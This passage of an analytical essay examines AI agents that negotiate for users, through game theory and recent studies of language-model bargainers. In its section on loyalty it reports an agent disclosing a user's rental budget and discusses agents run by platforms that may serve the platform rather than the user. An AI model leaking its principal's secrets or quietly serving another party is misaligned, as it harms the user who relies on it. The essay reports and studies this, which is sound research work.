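The result is suggestive, but a regulator setting prices is not quite a negotiator, and states that elect regulators may differ in other ways that affect prices. Few states have changed how they select regulators, so the cause is hard to identify. A 1984 review of the earlier studies concluded that the method of selection probably made little difference to the average customer. Besley gives more weight to the later work because it follows the same states over decades.

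Tougher regulators may also have made service less reliable. States with elected regulators had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, possibly because companies facing lower prices invested less in their networks. A principal could make a similar mistake by instructing an AI agent on price alone. An agent that presses every supplier for the lowest price may get it, along with slower deliveries or worse parts. Voters can see power cuts and vote on them, but a firm has to connect these problems to the agent's settings before it changes them.

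### One limit for a thousand deals

Even the best limit, 33.3, is risky in a single negotiation. The seller gets nothing a third of the time and between 33.3 and 66.7 otherwise. The expected gain is 33.3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 25.

Now suppose the seller uses the same limit with 1,000 different buyers. The expected total is about 33,300. Lucky and unlucky negotiations mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of deals. It is about 790, or a little over 2 per cent of the total.

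Repetition matters to anyone who dislikes risk. Suppose the seller values money by its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 is worth as much as going from 25 to 100. With a single item to sell, the seller does best with a limit of about 14.3, which closes 86 per cent of deals and brings in 30.6 on average. With 1,000 items, and the same attitude toward the total, the best limit is practically 33.3, because repetition removes most of the risk that called for caution.

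The legal scholar Galanter described the same difference among litigants in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. An accident victim usually has one claim, often large compared with what they own, and tends to avoid the worst possible outcome. An insurance company has thousands of claims and "can play the odds", losing some cases outright to gain more over the whole series. Galanter offered the essay as speculation, but he cited studies of car accidents in which insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones. He suggested that victims with large claims accepted less to avoid delay and risk.

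AI agents make it cheap to negotiate on this scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart has deployed Pactum's negotiating agents for low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers. A person with one refund claim against an airline also gets a cheap agent, which could help if the claim was previously too small to be worth pursuing. But the airline can spread its risk over all the claims it faces, while the claimant has only one, so if both behave sensibly, the airline can risk the tougher setting.

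If the seller is wrong about buyers in general, the error is the same in every deal, so repetition doesn't cancel it out. Suppose buyers' limits lie between 0 and 40, not 0 and 100 as the seller assumed. With a limit of 33.3, the seller then closes only one deal in six and makes about 5.8 per attempt, instead of the 10 a faithful limit would bring. Over 1,000 deals, the seller makes about 5,800 rather than 10,000, though a seller who checks the results after the first hundred will probably notice the problem.

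It also matters whether the 1,000 deals are with 1,000 different buyers. Galanter pointed out that someone who expects no further dealings with an opponent can fight hard without fear of reprisal. A firm that uses a tough agent on the same 50 suppliers every month may find that they raise their prices or stop answering. But such a firm also has a reputation to protect, like Schelling's insurance company, so repeated dealing can make its toughness more convincing as well as more likely to provoke reprisals.

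Human delegates do not always negotiate with their employer's attitude to risk. Galanter cites research showing that insurers sometimes took large cases to court when settling would have been better for them, because a big settlement could have damaged the career of the employee who approved it. An AI agent has no career to protect, so its limit can match what suits the firm over the whole series. But the manager who chooses the limit may still prefer one that is easy to defend, to protect their own career.

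### Options that nobody uses

Adding another kind of delegate to the available choices is also easy. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that an extra AI delegate can change who gains from a negotiation even if neither side uses it.

They started from about 80,000 simulated games played by 13 language models, in three settings:

- In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with delay.
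- In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller who value an item differently take turns naming a price.
- In the persuasion game, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to convince a buyer who does not know to pay a fixed price for it.

The games ran under different rules, such as whether the agents could send written messages or knew each other's private information. From the results, the researchers estimated how well each model does against every other model under each set of rules.

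They then calculated the outcome of a game between two principals, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model as their delegate. A regulator sets the rules in advance, picking those that make the Nash equilibrium fairest or most efficient. Finally, the researchers made one more model available and recalculated everything.

In their main example, from the bargaining game, the regulator wants an equal split. Alice and Bob can at first choose among four models. Alice then makes a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, available to both.

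| Situation | Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| New model, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| New model, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model and Bob would do much worse. To prevent this, the regulator switches to rules under which each agent knows how much the other loses from delay. Nobody uses the new model under these rules, but Alice still ends up better off than at the start and Bob worse off. She gains from having made the model available, because the regulator had to guard against it.

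The effect occurs only if someone changes the rules in response to the available options. Under fixed rules, an option that nobody uses cannot create a new equilibrium, because if neither principal wants to switch when the option is available, neither would have wanted to switch without it. At most, adding the option can eliminate an existing equilibrium and leave the principals in another that was already possible. In the price example, two principals who meet without a platform or regulator therefore have little to gain from adding settings they will never use. An online marketplace that adjusts its negotiation rules to the agents its users can choose would be in the regulator's position.

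The researchers checked every possible addition to every possible starting set of two or more models, which gave 53,079 cases for each game and each of the regulator's two goals. In the paper's January 2026 version, about a third of the cases in which one principal gained and the other lost involved a new model that neither of them used. This is a share of calculated combinations, so it does not measure how often anyone would achieve this effect in a real market. The effect became more common when the regulator could ban a few models, and rarer only when it could ban more.

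The size of the effect is also uncertain. All 13 models are from 2024 or early 2025. With 28 sets of rules across the three games and 169 possible pairings of models, each estimated payoff is based on about 17 simulated games on average. Differences of a few hundredths, such as Alice's gain of 0.03 in the example, could therefore be partly noise, but the equilibrium calculations treat the estimates as exact. Alice would also need to predict the regulator's response before releasing the model, and a small error in her estimates could leave her worse off than if she had released nothing.

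## How far can users actually set an AI negotiator's aims?

A seller can type a limit of 33.3 into an AI agent's instructions, but this helps only if the agent sticks to that limit. Elected representatives may depart from what voters want because of their own convictions, while an AI agent may depart from its user's instructions because of its training, its developer's rules and sometimes the commercial interests of the company that runs it.

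Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, proposed that economists treat generative AI as an economic agent with implicit preferences that are "not directly under the user's control." A user can prompt it to adopt other aims, but its training affects how far it follows the prompt. They also point out that a human consultant may want a project to succeed because it will look good on a résumé, whereas the AI in their model has no stake in anything after its conversation with the user. Such an AI lacks the concern for reputation that kept Schelling's insurance company firm, so its firmness has to come from its training or its instructions.

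### Habits from training

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models bargain when nobody tells them to be tough. In its game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for a chip of any other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers. The study included 144 games among 216 people, who each played two games and kept their gains from one.

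The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of agents built on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. They also used groups of "Bayesian" agents, a program written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, deletes those that don't fit each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. These are the results with three colours:

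| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Chips offered per chip requested (median, accepted offers) | Proposer's average gain (accepted offers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | 1.0 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.6 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.5 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.9 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o agents gave away more chips than they asked for, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave. The other players often refused, but a refusal used up only one turn and helped the agent make a better offer next time.

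These totals don't show how much a principal loses when its agent is generous. Every group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one GPT-4o agent gave away went to another. A principal whose agent gives 1.6 chips for every chip it gets would probably do badly against a Bayesian agent, but the researchers did not test this. They suggest that the habit may come from training on cooperative conversations, which they did not test either. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model draft several offers and choose among them, raised GPT-4o's share only from 62 to 64 per cent. That prompt encouraged more careful reasoning, not toughness, so the study shows the models' default behaviour but gives little evidence of how far a direct instruction could change it.

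Newer models do not all concede so readily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models still routinely give up contested positions after limited resistance, but the paper's scores are more mixed. In one of its games, Marketplace, an agent haggles for a buyer and is scored on the share of the gap between the two sides' true limits that the buyer keeps. Scores fell slightly from GPT-4.1 (0.80) to GPT-5.1 (0.77) and GPT-5.2 (0.73), but GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, leaving the seller almost none of the gap. In a second price game, based on classified advertisements, GPT-5.5 scored 0.75 and the three earlier models scored between 0.54 and 0.61.

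A score also depends on how well the other side bargains, so 0.985 does not mean that GPT-5.5 would do as well against a skilled seller. But the scores show that language models are not all soft bargainers. Two users who give different models the same limit may get different limits in practice.

### Training an agent to hold out

Hua and colleagues also tried to train the softness away. Their method, SocialRL, starts with Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion adjustable parameters. The model plays a complete negotiation and then receives a single score between 0 and 1 for the result it obtained for its principal. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The researchers trained one version of the model in each of six games, including dividing up items, agreeing the terms of a job, scheduling a meeting and the two price games.

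In the price games, the untrained model so rarely opened with a low offer that the algorithm had almost none to reinforce. The researchers therefore added a step, first training the model to imitate examples of better bargaining. After the full training, 78 per cent of buyers' opening offers were below their target price, compared with 3 per cent before.

The model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.84 in Marketplace and from 0.32 to 0.58 in the classified-advertisement game. Its average across all six games rose from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but below GPT-5.5's 0.71.

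The skill did not always carry over between games. Training on classified advertisements alone raised the Marketplace score to 0.49, but training on meeting schedules cut the classified-advertisement score roughly in half, to 0.17. A company that buys an agent trained to be firm on price should not assume it will also be firm on delivery dates.

An agent gains little by holding out if it reveals how far its principal would go. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget during a rental negotiation. They built 10,298 test cases, some about guarding private information and others about resisting manipulation, such as fake endorsements or false urgency. To train a model to guard information, they had a second model read each reply and try to infer the principal's secrets. The reward was a score for how well the reply served the task, minus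 half the share of sensitive information that leaked, with more damaging secrets counting for more.

They compared this training with a prompt that tells the model to reason about loyalty. The figures are the average leakage per reply:

| Model | No special prompt | Loyalty prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin-8B | 57% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 54% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 19% | 6% |
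| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 16% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 12% | not trained |

The loyalty prompt halved Llama's leakage, had no effect on Marin's and slightly increased Claude's. Training reduced leakage in all three small models. Their replies also became more useful for the task, so they had not simply learned to give less information. The two models tested against an opponent model not used in training kept more than 80 per cent of the reduction.

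Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the agents held out on price, and AI models did most of the scoring, although human raters largely agreed with them on a sample. Still, the results suggest that a user's prompt is less reliable than training, which developers mostly control. Using training in this way is a commercial decision, and a provider paid for each closed deal has little reason to do it.

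### When honesty toward your own agent pays

Suppose a user knows that an agent has some slant, whatever its source. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, worked out how much the user could gain by describing themselves falsely to the agent. In this model, the user tells the agent something about themselves, such as what an item is worth to them, and the agent turns that description into an action, such as a bid. The rule linking descriptions to actions is fixed, so the agent does not learn as it plays.

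The regret of an action is how much less it earns than the best available action, where an action is available if some description would lead the agent to take it. Dube's first theorem is that the most a principal can gain by misreporting equals the regret of the action that follows from an honest report. This is because a false description can only replace one available action with another, so lying gains nothing if an honest report already leads to the best one. Dube calls an agent loyal if it always picks the best action it can for the principal.

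The seller whose best limit was 33.3 illustrates the theorem. Three agents respond differently when this seller honestly states a value of 0:

| What the agent does with the stated value | Limit it holds | Seller's expected gain | Most the seller can gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it as the limit | 0 | 25 | 8.3 |
| Works out the best limit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Works out the best limit, then gives way by 10 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 0.75 |

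With the first agent, the seller should claim a value of 33.3. With the third, the seller should claim a value of 15, for which the best limit is 43.3, and the agent will then concede down to 33.3. With the second, the seller doesn't need to exaggerate, because the agent already bargains hard on the seller's behalf. Better agents could therefore make users more honest with their agents without making negotiations gentler.

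Dube's detailed results concern auctions, and the paper leaves bargaining as an open problem. The theorem applies to the price example because the two limits alone determine the price.

It also takes the other side's behaviour as given. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, a loyal delegate would accept the $1, so the recipient would lose the advantage of sending someone who prefers to refuse it. A loyal negotiator is therefore not always the best one, because it gives way whenever that is better for its principal at that moment, which Schelling's purchasing agent could not do.

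Users also have no proof that an agent is loyal. Dube notes that an agent run by a platform may serve the platform, and that current deployments assume loyalty without checking it. Users can run trials to estimate how much they would gain by misreporting. If the gain is large, the agent is not serving them well, but the trials would not show whether the cause is its training, its developer's rules or its provider's interests.

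### What a developer's rules do to honesty

Developers and platforms often place restrictions, which Dube calls guardrails, on what an agent may do. Suppose an agent bids on a client's behalf in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The item is worth 100 to the client, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best bid is 50, which wins half the time and leaves a profit of 50, for an expected gain of 25.

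Suppose the platform now caps bids at 40 per cent of the value the client reports. If the client honestly reports 100, the agent bids 40 and the expected gain falls to 24. If the client instead reports 125, the agent bids 50 and the expected gain is the full 25. The rule still allows a bid of 50, but the client must now report a higher value to get it.

Dube's second theorem says that no guardrail can have all three of these properties at once:

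- It is binding, so an honest report no longer leads to the best action.
- Honest reporting is still optimal.
- The best action is still available through some report.

The theorem holds because if an honest report does not lead to the best action but another report does, the client does better with the other report. The 40 per cent cap is binding but leaves the best bid available through another report, so honesty is no longer optimal. A 60 per cent cap keeps honesty optimal and the best bid available, but it is not binding. A flat maximum of 40, whatever the client reports, is binding and keeps honesty optimal because no report can get a bid of 50. The theorem assumes a single best action, but a more general version in the paper drops this assumption.

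The stage at which a rule applies also matters. The client has no reason to lie if the agent knows which actions the rule allows and chooses the best of them, but may gain by working around a filter that alters the agent's choice afterward.

Dube tested the first theorem's prediction on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in a simulated auction, with instructions to maximise the client's expected gain. Dube then reduced the higher bids using a formula the models did not know about. With every model, the client did better by overstating the item's value, by an average factor of 1.2 to 1.8 depending on the model. When Dube instead let five of the models choose from a menu of allowed bids that included the best one, four chose it after the client reported the value honestly.

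In Dube's test, 17 of the 25 models bid exactly as theory recommends at every value tried. Many current models pursue the aim they are given when the task is simple and the aim is explicit. That is harder to claim for long negotiations against an opponent who pushes back. Once the models bid well, the main result was close to inevitable, because it follows from the arithmetic of the reduction. Dube invented the reduction, so the test does not show how any company's real rules affect users.

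A negotiating platform could create the same problem. If it let agents hold out for no more than twice the seller's stated cost, sellers who wanted tougher agents would overstate their costs.

### How exaggeration can backfire

Overstating a preference works when the user knows how the agent will respond and what it could deliver. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, a user who lacks this knowledge asks an AI to write an email and states how much humour matters compared with professionalism. The AI picks the email that scores highest on the stated preferences, after subtracting a penalty that its designer attaches to humour.

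The value of an email to the user is its humour times one weight plus its professionalism times another, and the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.79 on humour and about 0.61 on professionalism. At first, only two emails are possible, one perfectly funny and not at all professional, the other the reverse. The funny email is worth 0.79 to the user but carries a penalty of 0.2, so an honest user gets the professional email, which is worth only 0.61. The user can get the funny email through corrective exaggeration, by claiming a humour weight above 0.8.

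Now suppose the AI can also write two emails that the user doesn't know are possible. One is fully professional and half as funny as it could be, with a penalty of 0.35. The other scores two-thirds on both qualities, with a penalty of 0.25.

| Humour weight the user states | Email the AI picks | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Professional and half funny | 1.01 |
| 0.79 (honest) | Two-thirds on both | 0.94 |
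| 0.90 | Funny and unprofessional | 0.79 |

A user who claims 0.90 now does worse than an honest user, and the best claim is an understatement. The user was right about the AI's bias but wrong about the options.

A seller who wants to stop an agent from giving way can make the same mistake by telling it that only the price matters. The agent may then reject an offer the seller would have preferred, with a slightly lower price but payment two months earlier.

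Corrections can also go out of date. A seller may write 50 so that a lenient agent will hold out for 40. If the developer then updates the model so that it follows instructions, a buyer with a limit of 45 will leave without a deal, even though both sides would have preferred a sale at 42.50.

Small errors in a correction cause little loss, but the loss grows faster than the error. The seller who wants a limit of 33.3 loses nine times as much by missing it by 30 points as by missing it by 10.

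Asking the agent to make the correction itself is also unreliable. Dube gave five models the formula that would reduce their bids and asked them to allow for it. Two did so almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected, which left an honest client further from the best result than when the models were not given the formula.

### Telling correction from strategy

A researcher cannot tell from the instructions alone which motive lies behind a high limit. It helps to also know the lowest price the principal would truly accept and the limit the agent actually holds. The researcher can find the agent's limit by giving it a series of fixed offers and recording which ones it takes.

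| Principal's true limit | Limit in the instructions | Limit the agent holds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 40 | Corrective exaggeration |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Strategic distortion |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | Both |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | Strategic distortion, or a correction for leniency that the agent does not have |

The last row shows why the numbers are sometimes not enough. A principal who wrongly expects the agent to give way ends up with an aggressive negotiator by accident. The effect on the buyer is the same as if the principal had chosen one deliberately.

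An experiment could separate the motives by varying the agent and the counterpart independently. For example, sellers could value an item at 40, with half given an agent that will go 10 points below its limit and half given one that holds its limit exactly. In each group, some sellers would face a buyer who makes a single fixed offer. The others would face a buyer's agent that splits the difference and whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

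Against the fixed offer, a sensible seller sets a limit of 50 for the lenient agent and 40 for the firm one, even if they would try to influence the price in another setting. Against the buyer's agent, sellers who only want to correct for leniency set the same limits. Sellers who also want to influence the price set 70 and 60, because the best limit for someone who values the item at 40 is 60. The difference between the limits for the lenient and firm agents therefore measures how much sellers correct for leniency, and the change in limits from the fixed offer to the buyer's agent measures how much they try to influence the price.

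Dube tested something similar in a version where the winner paid the rival's bid instead of their own. Under that rule, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth, so they have no strategic reason to misstate it. Dube's formula still reduced the higher bids, and bidders still benefited from overstating the value, by about 1.5 times on average, on all five models tested. All of that overstatement was corrective. Dube calculated which reports would benefit bidders but did not study what people choose to report.

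With human participants, the researchers would also need to let each seller watch the agent in trial runs. Otherwise a seller who has heard that chatbots give in easily might write 60 just to compensate, even though the agent is firm. If sellers have seen their agent hold its limit and still write 60 only when the buyer bargains, leniency can't explain their choice.

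## Does an aggressive setting work if the other side cannot see it?

A legislator who negotiates for a district has campaigned in public and voted on the record, so the other side usually knows something about them beforehand. An AI agent's toughness is often set in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a user or company writes for it. The counterpart does not normally see these instructions. Schelling's purchasing agent gained from a fixed spending limit because the seller knew about it. A seller who privately types "refuse anything below 40" sets the same kind of limit, but the buyer does not know about it.

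### When the buyer finds out

If the buyer in the original price example sees the seller's limit before choosing their own, the buyer's best limit is the same as the seller's, because a higher one would only raise the price. But if the buyer has already chosen a faithful limit of 100 and the agents discover each other's limits only during the talks, the prices are the same as before.

| Seller's limit | Price if the buyer sees it before choosing a limit | Price if the agents discover it during the talks |
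|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 |

Seeing the seller's limit early helps the buyer, who pays less in every row. It also doubles the seller's incentive to be tough, since each extra point on the limit raises the price by a full point instead of half a point.

A limit that the buyer discovers only during the talks still helps the seller, but as a sensible bid rather than as a commitment. Against buyers with unknown maximums, the seller's best limit is 33.3, the same number the seller would choose when submitting a sealed bid in person. A hidden aggressive setting works less well when the buyer has to act before learning anything about it.

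### One offer and a hidden limit

Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 100, and the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in whole numbers. A seller answering in person would accept 1, and a buyer who knows this offers 1. Now the seller sends an agent that refuses anything below 40. A buyer who knows about the limit offers 40, because keeping 60 is better than no deal. If the buyer doesn't know about the limit and offers 1, the agent refuses, and the seller loses the 1 they would have accepted in person.

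| Seller's limit | Buyer offers 1 | Buyer offers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (faithful) | seller 1, buyer 99 | seller 40, buyer 60 |
| 40 | no deal | seller 40, buyer 60 |

This table has two Nash equilibria. In one, the seller is faithful and the buyer offers 1. In the other, the seller has a limit of 40, and the buyer expects this and offers 40. The buyer can't gain by offering less, and the seller can't gain by changing a limit that the offer already meets. Because the buyer never tests the hidden limit, it affects the offer only through the buyer's expectation.

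The second equilibrium is fragile. Whatever the offer, the seller never earns more with the hidden limit than with a faithful one, and earns less if the offer is low. The seller has a reason to set the hidden limit only if it can change what the buyer expects, which a hidden number cannot do by itself.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a probability *q* that the limit is 40 and otherwise expects a faithful seller. Offering 40 leaves the buyer with 60 for certain, while offering 1 leaves 99(1 − *q*) on average. The buyer should therefore offer 40 when *q* is above about 39 per cent.

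A laboratory experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) comes close to this example. Pairs of German students divided 12 euros, and one student, the proposer, made the other a single offer. If there was no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer could not see. In another, the proposer saw a binding minimum before making the offer. The experiment had 288 participants across these two versions and a third in which both sides could commit. Each participant played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

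Responders set tougher limits when the other side could see them. By the last round, their visible minimums were about 2.7 euros higher than the hidden ones, and they earned about 2.3 euros more. Proposers did not earn significantly less, because deals were about 21 percentage points more likely. Most visible minimums were still near an equal split, far below what pure self-interest predicts, since a responder could have demanded 10 of the 12 euros. The participants bargained for themselves, and some hidden minimums probably reflected real dislike of unfair offers, so this is evidence about visibility, not delegates.

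### Katz's objection and his exceptions

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Michael Katz (1991) examined whether a principal can benefit from binding a delegate with a contract that outsiders cannot see. He concluded that the principal cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between a principal and a hired agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Hidden contracts then leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

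Koçkesen and Ok explain why. The outsider's behaviour can't depend on a contract that the outsider doesn't see. The principal therefore takes that behaviour as given and writes a contract that makes the delegate respond in the way that is best for the principal, which is what the principal would have done in person. If two parties move at the same time and their game has only one Nash equilibrium, hidden delegation doesn't change the outcome. This is a problem for several well-known models from the 1980s in which firms gain an advantage over rivals through their managers' contracts, because those models assume that rivals can see the contracts.

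The one-offer game has many Nash equilibria, including a matching limit and offer at 20, 40 or 60. Katz's result therefore doesn't rule out the price of 40, but it means a hidden limit can't produce any outcome that wasn't already a Nash equilibrium when the buyer deals with the seller in person.

Katz thought that his two conditions would typically fail. Firms have to motivate their staff and share risk with them, and contract terms written only for those purposes may also bind the delegate. Suppose the cheapest way to motivate a salesperson is to pay half of the amount by which the price exceeds 30, and that the salesperson must earn at least 5 for the effort of completing a sale to be worthwhile. The salesperson will then refuse any price below 40. A buyer who knows how firms in this trade usually pay their staff can work this out without seeing the contract, and offers 40.

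### How much does a small chance of being seen matter?

By contrast, *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps the principal even though the other side cannot observe it. The benefit depends partly on whether the parties meet repeatedly, since a counterpart can learn from past behaviour, on how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement, and on the type of delegation. The principal can either pay the delegate according to results (incentive delegation) or tell the delegate what to do (instructive delegation). Writing "Never accept less than 40" in a system prompt is instructive delegation.

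Even a small chance that the buyer will see the seller's limit can make an aggressive limit worthwhile. Suppose the seller chooses between limits of 0 and 40, and a buyer who sees nothing offers 1. With the faithful limit of 0, the seller earns 1 whether or not the buyer sees it. With a limit of 40, the seller earns 40 if the buyer sees it and nothing otherwise, so 40 is the better choice if the chance of being seen is above 1 in 40. A buyer who knows the odds should then expect a limit of 40 even without seeing it, and should offer 40.

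Koçkesen and Ok similarly found that tough delegation under a hidden contract fails a standard test, which repeatedly discards any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. It passes if there is any chance, however small, that the other side will see the contract. A system prompt that occasionally leaks may therefore be more useful to a tough seller than one that never does.

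### When hiring a delegate gives the game away

In Koçkesen and Ok's own model, the other side sees whether it faces a delegate but not the delegate's contract. In their game with offers of $1 or $5, the recipient can hire a delegate under the tough contract described earlier or under a weak one that pays the delegate for accepting either offer.

There are again two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the recipient doesn't hire a delegate because the proposer would assume that any delegate has a weak contract and would offer $1 anyway. In the other, the recipient hires a delegate, and the proposer, who thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough, offers $5.

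Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first kind is unreasonable. A recipient who plays in person gets the $1 for free, so paying a delegate to accept it wastes money. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They generalize this into a theorem about games in which the players take turns and only one side, the principal, can delegate. Suppose the game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the principal than the normal result of playing in person, and in which the other side always acts sensibly given what has happened so far. If delegates are cheap enough, and the other side interprets an unexpected delegate as part of some sensible plan, the principal will always hire one and gain by it.

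The theorem helps only a side that has something to gain. In the one-offer example, that is the seller, because the buyer makes the offer and can already get almost everything.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other side will treat an unexpected hire as deliberate. Koçkesen and Ok defend this assumption by arguing that people rarely hire by mistake, because hiring takes time, effort and money. They also acknowledge that an earlier experiment on this kind of reasoning, in a different game, gave mixed results.

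The argument is much weaker for AI agents, though this is an inference from a model of hired people. Using an AI agent often saves time, so a seller with a perfectly faithful limit has a good reason to use one, and the buyer can no longer conclude that an agent must be tough. If the buyer thinks 70 per cent of sellers use faithful agents for convenience and 30 per cent have set a limit of 40, an offer of 1 is worth 69.30 to the buyer on average and an offer of 40 is worth 60. The buyer offers 1, and the tough sellers lose their sales. The buyer could again infer toughness after seeing that the seller had paid extra for an agent known to bargain hard.

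In *Strategic Delegation*, an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), human subjects did not follow Koçkesen and Ok's reasoning. When the responder in a one-offer game used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see, the responder's share fell because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment did not test their theory, because it defined contracts differently and did not let the delegating player choose to play in person. Both points are fair, but many people who meet an AI agent won't know whether its user had a real alternative to using it.

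### Hidden delegates on both sides

If both sides can delegate in secret, theory rules out very little. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) proves that hidden contracts can support, in equilibrium, any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself. In the one-offer example, each side can guarantee itself only 0, so every price from 1 to 99 is possible. The two principals' expectations of each other determine the price.

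Some of these outcomes are better for both sides than bargaining in person. In an invented example, the buyer makes a single offer after the seller has decided whether to spend 20 on an improvement that raises the item's value to the buyer from 20 to 100. A seller who would accept 1 for the improved item will not pay for the improvement, and the buyer gets the plain item for 1. If the buyer expects the seller's agent to refuse less than 40 for an improved item, the seller can recover the cost of the improvement, so the seller makes it and sells the item for 40. The seller then gains 20 instead of 1, and the buyer gains 60 instead of 19.

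A hidden commitment can also keep a rival out of a market. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, consider a rival that gains 2 by entering if the existing firm tolerates it and loses 1 if the existing firm fights. Once the rival has entered, tolerating it costs the existing firm less than fighting. But the existing firm can sign a contract to pay an outsider whenever it tolerates a rival, with a payment large enough to cancel the saving. If the rival expects such a contract, it stays out, and the existing firm never has to pay. The arrangement can work whether or not the rival sees the contract, but it fails if the firm and the outsider can freely rewrite it after entry. AI settings have the same weakness if a user can change them during the talks.

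### Blurred views of the settings

A counterpart may see an agent's settings only imperfectly, for example through a leaked prompt that could be out of date. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first.

The price example shows how this can happen. Suppose the buyer gets a report saying whether the seller's limit is 0 or 40, and the report is right 99 times in 100. The seller's agent also serves some small customers who can't pay 40, so a limit of 40 costs the seller 1 in lost sales.

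If the buyer were certain that the seller had chosen 40, the buyer would treat a report of 0 as one of the rare errors and offer 40 anyway. The seller could then switch to 0, still receive 40 and save the 1, so the buyer can't be certain of 40. The buyer can, however, be certain of a limit of 0. In that case the buyer offers 1 whatever the report, dismissing any report of 40 as an error even though reports are nearly perfect, and the seller gains nothing by choosing 40.

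van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on considering only pure strategies, in which each side settles on one choice with certainty. The example has another equilibrium in which both sides sometimes vary their choices. The seller sets a limit of 40 about 98.5 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise, so a report of 0 is now worth taking seriously. A buyer who gets one offers 40 about 97 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise, which is just enough of a penalty to make the seller indifferent between the two limits. The seller earns about 39 on average, the same as with perfect reports.

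*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) gives a similarly reassuring result for games with several players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfect observation can still be approximately reached in equilibrium when the noise is small. The players may reach a different outcome, however.

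*The Fragility of Commitment* identifies a related problem. If the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's choice, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the choice were unobservable. A buyer who is certain of the seller's limit won't pay to check it, and a seller who knows this has no reason to keep to the limit. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for instance if they make mistakes that lose them a little more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. The students who set visible minimums were in the easiest situation because the proposer saw the number on a screen for free.

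### Why an AI agent may fit Katz's case better than a salesperson

Katz expected his negative result not to apply to real contracts, because people need motivation and dislike risk. An AI agent's user doesn't have to pay it a wage or compensate it for effort or for the chance that a deal falls through. The salesperson refused prices below 40 because of a commission and some paperwork, both of which a buyer could predict. A buyer has no comparable way to predict what a user has typed into a prompt. To isolate the strategic motive, Koçkesen and Ok assume that a delegate's work takes no effort, which is a simplification for a salesperson but close to literally true for an AI agent.

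This suggests that Katz's case against hidden commitment applies more strongly to AI agents than to most hired negotiators. It is an inference from his conditions, and no experiment described here tests it directly. It also assumes that agents do what their users want, but training can give a model its own bargaining habits.

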